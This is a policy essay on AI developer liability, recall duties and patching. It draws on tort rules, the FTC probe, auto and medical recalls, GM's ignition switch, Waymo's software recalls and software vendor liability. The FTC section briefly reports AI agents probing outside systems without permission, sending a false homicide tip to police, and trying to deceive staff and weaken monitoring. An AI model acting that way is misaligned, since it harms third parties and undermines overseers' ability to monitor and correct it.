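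State courts can follow their own rules. In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the California Supreme Court admitted evidence of repairs in strict liability cases. According to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, the court reasoned that a large company worried about its image and future lawsuits would make the repair anyway. A 1997 amendment adopted the opposite rule for federal courts. California's approach matters because several suits against OpenAI are in that state's courts.

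*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) points out that courts also disagree about what counts as a remedial measure, because the rule never defines the term. If a developer updates a chatbot to make it faster and happens to remove the dosage flaw, a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the update counts.

European law offers less protection. Under the 2024 directive, courts consider a recall, among other circumstances, when deciding whether a product is defective, although a product is not defective merely because a better version came later.

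### Ramakrishnan's case that liability can be perverse

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, largely defends negligence as the main rule for AI, but concludes that liability after harm is "in certain respects perverse". A developer that tests its model can offer the tests as evidence of reasonable care. But the test records may also help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and may show that the company knew of the risk. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the company.

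Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation. Ramakrishnan thinks it is more troubling for AI because a few companies hold so much of the expertise, and society relies on them to discover dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as models that evade human control. Makers of cars and chemicals also test their products partly because agencies can require it. AI differs less in this respect now that the EU and some American states require reports from frontier developers, but the state reports mainly cover catastrophic risks.

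Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to help only a little. The developer would pay whether or not it knew of the flaw, but proof of bad conduct would still raise the damages. Strict liability could also make matters worse by giving developers more reason to hide what caused the harm. If a criminal uses an open-weight model in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was, whereas a hosted model leaves logs. A strictly liable developer has a reason to choose the release that is harder to trace. Under negligence, the developer also has to consider that a jury may find the open release careless.

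A developer that learns it has caused an enormous harm may expect the resulting lawsuit to bankrupt it. With little left to lose, it may race to build a more profitable and more dangerous model before it loses the case, in the hope of surviving.

The early lawsuits give developers one reason to test. In the case over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, OpenAI's defence relies on the safety tests it ran before and after release. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, a claim that is hard to support without records of testing. A developer is in the worst position if it found a flaw and did nothing, so liability for negligence probably discourages testing most where the developer doesn't expect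 to fix what it finds.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

In July 2026, Mark Geistfeld argued that safeguards can also create liability. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

The 1998 Restatement treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the maker's intended design, so the maker is strictly liable for it. An airbag's maker intends it to open when its sensors detect certain conditions. If the airbag follows that design and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. But developers often instruct an AI safeguard to achieve the safe result itself, such as "filter harmful content". Any harmful answer that gets through then departs from what the developer intended, however good the filter is. Geistfeld calls the resulting strict liability a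 "perfection tax", because the developer pays whenever its safeguard is less than perfect.

Suppose a chatbot without a filter would poison 100 people, at $50,000 each. Proving a defective design is difficult, so the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, or $500,000. A filter would stop 80 of the poisonings, but the other 20 would count as malfunctions and cost the developer $1 million. The developer would therefore save money by leaving out a filter that prevents $4 million of harm. A filter that stopped 95 poisonings would leave only $250,000 to pay, so on these figures liability for malfunctions discourages mediocre safeguards but not very good ones. Engineers often have only mediocre safeguards when they first discover a danger.

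The tax would be smaller if juries found the chatbot without a filter unreasonable, which becomes more likely as filters become common. Geistfeld derives the tax from the logic of the Restatement, and a court might refuse to follow that logic.

Geistfeld proposes returning to the consumer expectations test in section 402A of the previous Restatement. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, not whether it did everything the developer hoped. People who have read an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so one harmful answer would not prove a malfunction.

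This removes the penalty for trying, but gives developers a reason to lower users' expectations. A notice that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes is easy to add, and a developer might argue that nobody who saw it could expect correct doses. Courts would have to require warnings to describe the particular danger. The test also doesn't easily fit victims who never used the model.

Ramakrishnan proposes a different rule for malfunctions. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, but the developer could respond with evidence of its care. A developer would then benefit from having a good filter, even an imperfect one.

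### Ways to remove the reward for ignorance

The simplest remedy is to make a developer liable for what it should have known, as section 10 of the Restatement already does for warnings. Under this rule, the developer in the log search example that doesn't search would owe $2.25 million on average if a court held it responsible. It will search if it thinks the chance of that is more than about 24%. But if only one victim in six sues, it would owe at most $375,000 on average, which is less than the cost of searching and patching. The rule therefore gives developers too little reason to search when most victims don't sue because they don't know what harmed them.

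Enforcing a duty to test and keep records doesn't depend on the victims. An official can check whether the developer searched its logs without having to work out what the search would have found. Ben-Shahar doubted the value of punitive damages for delay because courts can't establish what a company knew and when. Dated incident reports would often settle that, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would let a court hold missing records against the developer. But a developer may run only the required tests.

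Legislators could also change how much developers pay for disclosing or hiding a flaw. Ben-Shahar would reduce a company's liability after a recall, even to zero for products sold before it learned of the danger. Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers consider extra damages against a developer that fails to find and disclose the harm it causes. In the dosage example, a company that hides the flaw expects fifteen future victims to sue. If each could collect triple damages, the company would pay $2.25 million. If it announced the patch, it would pay $1.35 million, even if all 25 unaware victims sued. Extra damages fit the example better, because reducing liability would take money from the April patient to reward the developer. However, courts would have to exempt developers that disclose late from the extra damages, or those developers would have another reason to stay silent.

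Reducing liability can also discourage recalls. Hua's *Product Recall and Liability* studies a rule under which customers who ignore a recall lose their right to compensation. More customers then return the product, which makes recalls more expensive for the firm. This effect matters little for a hosted model, which the developer can patch without users' help.

Protected reporting is a milder version of the discount. American pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA can avoid some penalties. Under a similar rule for AI, victims might not be able to use a developer's report as evidence in court if the developer filed it promptly with a regulator, but they could still prove the same facts from the logs. The rule would work best for near misses, which have no victims.

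Whistleblower rules can bring out test results that managers have buried, but not flaws that nobody tested for. Outside auditors can run the missing tests if the developer gives them enough access. Ramakrishnan would consider extra damages for developers that don't hire independent investigators, but also notes that former employees of the leading companies founded many of the best-known testing groups. Some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies. Audits would be more reliable if a regulator chose the auditor and guaranteed its access.

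Most of these solutions work better together. Required records make a "should have known" standard easier to apply, and auditors can check the records. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough, and wants independent parties to have the legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### The FTC investigation

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is an early test of whether disclosing safety incidents exposes developers to regulatory action. In September 2026 both companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. On 14 October the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).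 On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). In its filing for a stock market listing, made public the same day, Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny.

The September disclosures can't have caused the FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, because CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its start to the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. This suggests that keeping quiet carries its own risk, though a developer watching the investigation might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Google had also disclosed incidents, and the press reports did not name it as a recipient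 of the October demands.

The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can deceive customers without meaning to. Under the agency's long-standing policy, advertisers need a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it. A developer that advertises a chatbot as safe without having tested it therefore risks legal action, while one that publishes its test failures is harder to accuse of deception.

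The companies kept disclosing problems. Lau and colleagues list several disclosures from October, including Anthropic's report on the 9th that its agents had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. On the 20th, after the subpoenas, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems. By then disclosure may not have been entirely voluntary, because the White House had reacted to Anthropic's report by announcing that all AI companies must immediately notify it of incidents and remedy them. One advantage of a duty that applies to every company is that none suffers for disclosing first.

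### Evidence that any of this changes behavior

Nobody knows whether Rule 407 leads companies to make more repairs. Harvard Wiki's *The Exploding Pinto*, a teaching text on evidence law, notes that there are no data testing the rule's central assumption, and that most individuals have probably never heard of the rule. Large manufacturers have lawyers who know it well, but Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box* finds no data on them either. Developers' choices about what to investigate are even harder to study, because there is no record of flaws that nobody looked for.

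The evidence that lawsuits bring hidden information to light is somewhat better. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study in which private litigants' investigations helped start car recalls, and several studies in which harm to a company's reputation deterred it more than having to pay damages. If so, developers may worry more about the publicity that follows a disclosure than about a jury's verdict, and rules of evidence will have a limited effect.

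The documented complaints about AI companies mostly concern speed. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch it before a Google model. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about poor supervision of model tests to avoid delaying releases. A company racing its competitors has this reason to look less closely for flaws under any liability rule, and keeping its reports or patches from juries would not remove it.

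## What recall duties have achieved for cars, medical products and consumer goods

Car makers, like AI developers, compete to bring out new models, and since 1966 American law has required them to report safety defects in cars they have already sold. Makers of medicines, medical devices and household goods have similar duties. Decades of recalls offer some evidence on whether a duty to correct products works and whether it leads companies to build safer ones in the first place.

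### From the first complaint to the free repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls. Drivers can complain to the agency about faults such as an engine cutting out, and its staff read every complaint. According to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*, no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Manufacturers also hear about problems from dealers, warranty claims and lawsuits. An early warning rule, reproduced on govinfo, requires large manufacturers to tell the agency about every US death mentioned in a claim against them.

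If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a more detailed engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the evaluation and 18 months for the analysis. At that pace, the agency would take 26 months to investigate the dosage chatbot, which would poison about 260 people in that time.

Most recalls begin without a completed investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, a maker must report a defect within five working days after either the maker or NHTSA determines that it affects safety. The maker then has 60 days to write to the owners, according to LegalFix, and must repair or replace the car at no charge or refund the price. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after hearing the maker's objections, and can go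 to court to enforce the order.

A maker that breaks these rules can owe up to $27,874 for each violation, and each vehicle counts as a separate violation. But eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* caps the total for a related series of violations at $139,356,994. A maker reaches that cap at about 5,000 cars, so hiding a defect in five million cars risks no larger fine than hiding it in 5,000.

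People who mislead the agency can also face criminal charges. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) protects those who correct a false or missing report within 30 days, if they did not know that the violation would lead to a death or serious injury. Some people want similar protection for reporting AI incidents.

The weakest part of the system is that the five-day deadline starts with a determination the maker usually makes itself, not with the first complaint or death. NHTSA holds that a maker can't gain time by putting off the decision, but the agency then has to show when the maker should have made it.

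### Medicines, medical devices and changes approved in advance

The FDA relies more on fixed deadlines. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect. Medical device makers have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, and five working days if the public needs urgent protection. These deadlines start when the company learns of the event, whether or not it thinks its product was at fault.

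The FDA can order a company to recall a dangerous device. For most drugs it can only request a recall, but companies rarely refuse, and the FDA can also withdraw approval or ask a court to order the stock seized.

Frequently changing software fits badly into this system, because the FDA was used to reviewing a device once and then each significant change to it. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) urges the agency to put less effort into approval and more into monitoring devices in use. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes the FDA as already moving that way.

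One result is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The maker of an AI device submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, the data and tests it will use to check each one, and the risks the changes might bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without asking again. Any other significant change still needs a new review.

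Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours on scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, as long as the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. Hospitals get the improvement in weeks rather than months because the FDA has already judged the test that the new version must pass.

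The advance plan works because the software does one thing that the maker can measure. The developer of a general chatbot could probably write such a plan for a patch, such as a drug-dose filter, but not for a new model version, which may answer millions of different kinds of question differently.

FDA approval can also protect device makers from lawsuits. According to The Regulatory Review, the Supreme Court's protection for approved devices does not extend to those the FDA has merely cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing device. Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, so patients can still sue the makers.

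### Toys, heaters and other consumer goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers most household goods. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect in its product could create a substantial hazard. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days.

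This deadline is harder to put off than the one for cars, because it starts when the company receives the information, not when it reaches a decision. Even so, the commission has fined many companies for reporting months or years late.

The commission can order a company to repair, replace or refund a dangerous product, but only after a formal hearing, which can be slow. It therefore offers a quicker route for companies that report a problem and start a recall within 20 working days. If a company does this, the commission's staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. Ben-Shahar warned that recalls tend to invite lawsuits, and the quicker route removes one piece of evidence that lawyers could use in them.

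### Who starts recalls, and what shareholders lose

NHTSA oversaw nearly 900 recalls in 2020, covering more than 55 million vehicles and other items, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Vehicle safety issue we want to hear from you*. By NHTSA's count, its defects office has just over 90 staff, so the system depends on companies to start most recalls themselves.

Spier reports that in a study of car recalls by Rupp and Taylor (2002), makers started about 80% of the recalls and the government started the rest. Makers were more likely to start the cheaper recalls, and the government was more likely to start the large ones. This pattern is consistent with makers resisting expensive recalls, but it doesn't prove that they do, since the government may concentrate on defects that affect the most cars.

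The expensive corrections for a developer are those that make the model worse. A developer would probably fix the dosage flaw without much prompting once the story was public, but might resist adding a filter that blocked a tenth of its customers' requests. A regulator with a small staff should expect to spend most of its time on corrections like the filter.

If shareholders punish recalls heavily, a company has a reason to avoid defects whatever the law says. Economists measure shareholders' reaction by comparing the change in a company's share price around the recall announcement with the change they would expect from the market's movement. If a car maker is worth $50 billion and its shares fall 1% more than expected, shareholders have lost $500 million. If the repairs will cost $100 million, investors must expect another $400 million of damage, perhaps from lawsuits or lost sales.

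Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied drug and car recalls and found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls, and that the shares of rival companies fell too. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reanalysed the car recalls, correcting what they regarded as errors in the sample, and found little evidence that shareholders lost anything. Barber and Darrough (1996) found significant shareholder losses from recalls by American and Japanese car makers between 1973 and 1992.

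Shareholders probably lose something, but the size of the loss is too uncertain to replace a legal duty. Rivals' shares also fall, perhaps because buyers who hear of one defective drug or car become wary of the whole industry. If so, companies that did nothing wrong bear part of the loss, and the company responsible bears less than the full cost. An AI developer whose model caused a well-known accident might similarly damage trust in all chatbots.

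Used-car buyers seem to react more narrowly to recalls. Spier cites a 1987 study by Hartman, which found that a recall lowered the resale price of the affected models but not of others.

### Products that nobody brings back

A recall notice works only if the owner responds, and many owners never do. Spier gives an estimate from the early 2000s that a third of recalled vehicles are never repaired, while NHTSA's later estimates are closer to a quarter. Hoffer and colleagues found in 1994 that owners of newer domestic cars respond more often than owners of older foreign ones.

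People return household goods much less often. In the 1980s, the BernzOMatic Company recalled gas heaters after their carbon monoxide had killed almost 40 people. It offered $250 for each heater, which had originally cost $35. Even so, more than 7,000 of the 40,000 heaters probably stayed in people's homes. At a 2017 workshop, Consumer Product Safety Commission staff reported that only about 6% of recalled products already in consumers' hands had been corrected.

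Clearer recall notices may help a little, but owners still have to open the letter and spend time taking the car to a dealer. In 2011 the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that recall letters carry the word "urgent" in large type and identify the owner's car by its vehicle identification number, and NHTSA adopted the advice.

Recall repairs seem to prevent accidents. Bae and Benítez-Silva (2011) compared car models over time and estimated that a 10% rise in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.8% to 1.6%. Models whose owners had recall repairs done more often had fewer accidents in later years, though those owners may also drive more carefully, which could explain part of this second result.

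### Whether recalls lead to safer designs

These benefits come after the sale, and the effect of a recall duty on safety spending before it is harder to establish. In a mathematical model by Marino (1997), which Spier summarises, lawsuits alone give makers too little reason to design safe products, and the threat that a regulator will audit them and order a recall partly makes up for this.

The evidence from companies is encouraging but limited. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) followed 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011. When a brand recalled more cars, it tended to have fewer recalls and injuries afterwards, partly because its later cars were more reliable. The effect was stronger for makers that used the same parts in many models, perhaps because lessons from one model applied to others.

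Another explanation is that a year with very large recalls is often an unlucky year, and the next one would probably have been better anyway. A big recall also brings the maker more attention from the regulator and the press, which could produce the same improvement.

Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied car makers from 1966 to 1999 and found that makers learned more from recalls they started themselves than from recalls they were ordered to make, as measured by how many forced recalls followed. The researchers suggest that managers who are ordered to recall a car tend to respond defensively and look less deeply into the cause. But makers that volunteer may have been better managed to begin with, which could also explain the difference.

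Both studies compare companies under the same law, so they show what makers do after a recall but not how much care makers would have taken if nobody could have ordered a recall. No country has dropped its recall duties for some makers and kept them for others, so a direct test may never exist.

The results may also not carry over to AI models, even if they are right about cars. Suppose a recall costs a car maker $100 for each of 2 million cars, or $200 million. A better test that lowers the chance of this recall from 10% to 5% would save the maker $10 million on average. If the maker could instead repair every car over the internet for $1 million, the same test would save only $50,000. A duty to patch a hosted model would therefore encourage less testing than a car recall does, unless something else made the flaw costly, such as damages or a period off the market.

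### GM's ignition switch

A recall duty can also fail if the maker does not report a defect. General Motors (GM) began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt in late 2004 with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also cut the power steering and disabled the airbags.

GM's engineers knew about the stalling from the start, but the company classed it as an inconvenience to customers, not a safety problem. In 2005 it rejected a better switch that would have added about a dollar to the cost of each car. The following year an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so investigators who later wondered why newer Cobalts had fewer problems found no record of the change.

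The regulator, NHTSA, missed the connection as well. A Wisconsin state trooper who investigated a fatal Cobalt crash concluded in 2007 that the switch might have disabled the airbags, and NHTSA received a copy of the report. That same year an NHTSA official proposed an investigation into the car's airbags, but the agency decided there was no clear pattern.

A lawsuit finally exposed the faulty switch. The parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, sued GM, and an engineer working for them took apart old and new switches and found that they differed. GM started its recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

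GM later admitted that it had known of the safety defect since the spring of 2012. The rule gave it five working days to report the defect, and it reported nearly two years late. NHTSA fined it $35 million, then the largest amount the law allowed. GM took in about $155 billion in 2013, so the fine equaled about two hours of revenue. Under today's higher limit, NHTSA could have fined GM about $54 for each recalled car. The Justice Department settled a criminal case against GM for $900 million in 2015.

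GM's failure lay more in deciding what counted as a safety problem than in repairing cars. Once it had labelled the stalling an inconvenience, no deadline applied. An AI developer could likewise avoid a deadline by classing a flaw as a matter of "quality" or "user experience". OpenAI might reasonably have classed sycophancy that way before users began to report how the April 2025 update was affecting them.

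The GM case also supports Sharkey's view that regulation and lawsuits work better together. The regulator had the trooper's report and did not act on it, but the Meltons' lawyers had a reason to keep investigating.

### Waymo's software recalls

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, owns all of its cars and can update their software remotely. Its recalls, several of them filed since 2025, are therefore the nearest existing example of what a recall duty would mean for a hosted model.

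| What the cars did wrong | Recalled | Cars | When a fix reached every car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove on past stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 |
| Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where cars could drive on 20 April; permanent fix still in development in May |
| Entered construction zones on freeways | June 2026 | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 |
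| Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | November 2026 | 4,488 | None by 30 November |
| Misjudged police directing traffic by hand | November 2026 | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus defect to a software release in August 2025. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software then classified some cars as blocking a school bus, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing.

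Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Every car had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. No car hit anyone, though police had issued 12 citations by then.

That is fast for a car recall, and no owner had to do anything. But Waymo's safety board did not decide to hold a recall until 2 December, after the repair was complete, so the five-day deadline to report started only then. The gap between repair and recall was longer in an earlier case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covered software older than its release of 7 November 2024. When a maker can update its software, a recall may only be a notice about a version that has already been replaced.

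NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 without waiting for the company. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the investigation.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas officials to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district disagreed. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the district counted five more violations in November and another on 1 December.

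One cause was a remote worker's mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus. If a developer patches a model but leaves the people and tools around it unchanged, those people and tools may still cause the same harm.

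In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) notes Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus citation since March, so later changes may have solved the problem. But the agency began to check the fix a year after Waymo had made it, and it aims to complete such inquiries in eight months, so the cars will probably be running different software by the time it reaches a conclusion.

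The freeway recalls raise the same doubt. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving other hazards too much priority or failing to recognise the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving again, updated every car between 16 and 29 June, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

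After the update, Waymo cars still entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Another car used the shoulder to try to get round police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a new recall on 19 November without a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

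A company may file a recall report before it has a remedy, but NHTSA expects one eventually. After the recall over flooded roads, NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report once it could describe the permanent fix. In the meantime, the company can keep its cars off the roads where the fault appears. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car drove into floodwater on 20 April, and Waymo put new limits on the whole fleet the same day.

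Restricting the product until a repair is ready was probably the most effective part of the system, and it is also the part that costs Waymo money. The company can send out an update for very little, but it loses fares every day its cars are off the freeway. California's ban imposed the same pressure through the state's power over driving permits, not federal recall law. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, such a ban will also make some passengers less safe when they switch to ordinary taxis.

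### What would work for AI models

The developer of a hosted model can update it remotely, so a recall does not depend on owners responding to a letter. Waymo reached all of its cars this way within two weeks, while car makers still fail to reach roughly a quarter of theirs after years. Recalling an open-weight model would be more like recalling the gas heaters, except that the developer would have no customer list and users could keep copies at no cost.

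Remote updates do not help anyone notice the flaw. Waymo's errors happen on public streets, where police officers can see them and school bus cameras can record them, but a chatbot gives a wrong dose in a private conversation. A rule like the early warning rule for car makers could partly make up for this by requiring developers to send the regulator every claim or complaint that mentions a death or serious injury, including those they consider unfounded.

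The reporting period for AI developers should also start earlier than it does for carmakers. GM could delay reporting by not calling its defect a safety problem, and Waymo's reporting period began after it had finished its repair. The rules for medical devices and consumer goods are better models because the period starts when the company learns of an injury or a likely hazard. Companies still report late under those rules, so fines matter too. A limit of $139 million is too low for a developer with billions of dollars in revenue. A fine that grew with each month of delay would give the developer a reason to report in the first month.

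Finally, someone has to check that the patch works. The recall system for cars is good at counting how many cars have received a repair, which was the right measure when the repair was a new part. But a software update can reach every car and still not fix the fault. An AI regulator could borrow from the FDA's advance plans and have the developer agree beforehand on the test a patch must pass. In the dosage case, the developer would publish the chatbot's error rate before and after the patch, and repeat the test after each later update. A regulator that checked the results within a month would know far sooner than NHTSA does whether the fault had come back.

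## What patching without general liability has done for software

Car makers repair defects because the law requires it. Software companies have released free patches for more than twenty years, although the law has rarely required them to or made them pay for harm caused by flaws in their products. They are the best example of how companies that can fix a product remotely behave when most of the pressure to fix it comes from customers and publicity.

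Microsoft changed how it handles security after an attack in 2001, though no court had ordered it to. In July of that year Code Red, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next, infected more than 300,000 computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had published a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. The following January Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features, and since October 2003 Microsoft has released most of its security patches on a fixed day each month.

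### Why software companies seldom pay

The licence is usually the first obstacle for a customer who seeks compensation for losses caused by a bug. Most software licences disclaim warranties and limit damages to the licence fee or less, and American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. In M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software (2000), a building contractor used Timberline's program to prepare a bid that came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a newer version to some customers who had encountered it. The Washington Supreme Court still upheld the clause that limited damages to the licence fee. Mortenson was in much the same position as the August patient, except that it had accepted the terms.

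Strict liability offers a way round the licence, but only for products, and the 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods when interpreting sales contracts, but they have been reluctant to call it a product when somebody sues over a defect. Recent decisions on dating apps and chatbots depart from that reluctance. Peck notes that even where software counts as a product, a court that judges it as of the date of sale may not expect the maker to upgrade it.

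The economic loss rule stops many of the remaining claims, because a person who has lost only money usually cannot sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract. Most software failures cost only money. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped the company's liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's claim of gross negligence go forward, partly because such caps often don't cover gross negligence.

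These barriers are lower for physical injury. The economic loss rule does not apply to a poisoning, and a licence cannot bind a patient who never accepted it. When a chatbot gives a wrong dose, its developer is therefore more exposed to liability than Timberline was, but developers have much the same protection as Timberline when an AI agent loses a business customer's money.

### The argument over vendor liability

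Security specialists have long wanted to remove some of this protection. In 2002 the US National Research Council suggested that legislators consider exposing software vendors to more liability, and a House of Lords committee made a similar recommendation in 2007. They reasoned that companies will spend too little on security if they don't bear the losses from insecure software. Opponents answered that nobody can write a large program without flaws, that criminals do most of the damage, and that lawsuits would hurt small firms and volunteers most.

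Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer, proposed a compromise on software liability in 2011. A vendor that published its source code and let users switch off any part of it would owe them no more than a refund, because they could inspect the code and protect themselves. Any other vendor would be liable for the harm its software did in normal use. This compromise would work badly for open-weight models, because nobody can read a model's parameters to find a particular flaw and remove it.

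In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits. The duty would fall on the company that sold the finished product rather than on volunteers who wrote its components.

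The Biden administration consulted law professors and companies about software liability, but Congress did not pass a liability law before the administration left office in January 2025 and has not passed one since. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped a plan to have federal officials check software suppliers' statements about their security practices.

A safe harbour needs a written definition of good practice. Software engineers have found one hard to settle, even though they have agreed for years on many basic precautions, such as checking the length of any input before storing it. Developers of AI models agree on less, so they would probably find it harder.

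### What makes vendors patch faster

If courts seldom make vendors pay, publicity may explain much of the patching. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied flaws recorded by CERT, an American centre that collects reports of them, and by the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that publishing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Raising the daily chance of a patch from 1% to 2.5%, for example, would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than commercial vendors.

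Publishing a flaw may speed up patching less than it appears to, because people who find flaws sometimes wait to publish until a patch is nearly ready. But vendors have a financial reason to hurry. Telang and Wattal found in 2007 that a vendor's shares fell by about 0.6% on average when a flaw in its product became public, and by more if no patch was available.

The law also seems to speed up patches. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) used survival analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how long flaws last before vendors patch them. The data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's computer emergency team and vendors' own websites. Vendors were faster to patch flaws that could let an intruder read or alter data than flaws that could knock a service offline. They also patched faster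 under legislative pressure. Because vendors faced little general liability in those years, this is evidence for regulation more than for lawsuits.

Both studies measure how fast vendors correct flaws, not how many flaws they ship. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) came closer to measuring whether years of patching make a program safer. It followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose programmers take unusual care over security, through fifteen versions in seven and a half years. Of the flaws reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, so the program was getting safer, but slowly, since the old flaws had a median life of at least 2.6 years.

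That improvement depended on keeping the old code, and 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged from the first. An AI developer can't rely on the same process, because retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once, and a flaw that engineers removed from one model may return in the next.

### When liability does better than patching

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) uses a mathematical model to compare three policies: making vendors pay for damage from attacks, making them pay users' patching costs, and setting a government security standard.

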